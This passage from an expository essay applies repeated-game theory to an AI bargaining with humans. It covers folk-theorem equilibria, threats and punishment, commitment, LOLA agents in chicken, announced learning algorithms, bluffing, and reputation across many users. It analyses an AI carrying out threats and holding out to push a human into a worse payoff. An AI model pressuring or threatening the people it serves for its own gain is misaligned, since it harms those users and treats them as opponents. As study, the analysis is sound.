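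Carrying out its threat in the second equilibrium would reduce the AI's average payoff to only 0.5 if the human kept playing L. The basic theorem does not require that players would be willing to carry out their threats. In 1986, Fudenberg and Maskin proved a stricter version in which they would, because anyone who fails to punish faces further punishment.

The payoffs and the players' patience are the same in both equilibria, so we cannot use them to predict whether the human will hold the AI to D or the AI will get the human to accept 0.6. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same problem. When the players are patient, some equilibria give both players 3, some give the program 3.73 and the human 1.91, and others give the human the larger payoff.

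A reputation for commitment can narrow the range of equilibria when one player is patient and the other is not. When both are patient, each has a reason to act as if only the other will adapt. This led two LOLA agents to crash repeatedly in the game of chicken.

The learner can also be the one who commits. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) studies a learner who announces a whole learning algorithm to an opponent, who then plans the best sequence of moves against it. The algorithm in effect offers the opponent a menu of long-run outcomes. The learner knows only how likely each type of opponent is, but can efficiently compute the best menu that keeps its regret low. If the opponent departs from the menu, the algorithm can switch to no-swap-regret learning as a defence.

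Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also cite a proof that in some games a learner facing an uncertain opponent cannot get its Stackelberg value in any Nash equilibrium. The learner can therefore do better by committing than it could in any outcome it could reach without commitment.

### Reasoning about each other's reasoning

Suppose the AI plays D 60% of the time, and the human plays L to try to get the AI to play D 80% of the time. Holding out lowers the human's payoff by 0.2 a round, and success would raise it by 0.2 a round. If the AI suspects a bluff, it will wait for the human to give in. A human who expects this has no reason to hold out. But if the AI knows that bluffing is pointless, it should be more inclined to believe a human who holds out anyway, which makes bluffing worthwhile again.

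In equilibrium, each player's expectations about the other are correct, which ends this regress. But by the folk theorem, many sets of expectations can be correct, so which one the players settle on must depend on something other than the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma with chat, it may have depended on GPT-5.2's messages, which proposed a simple rule before the players had built up a history.

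The number of people an AI deals with could also matter. If other users can see what it does, giving in to one person may encourage the rest to hold out, as in the chain-store game, so the AI has more to lose by yielding than that person has to gain. But users who can see one another's results can also hold out together, and then the AI can no longer treat each refusal as a small loss.
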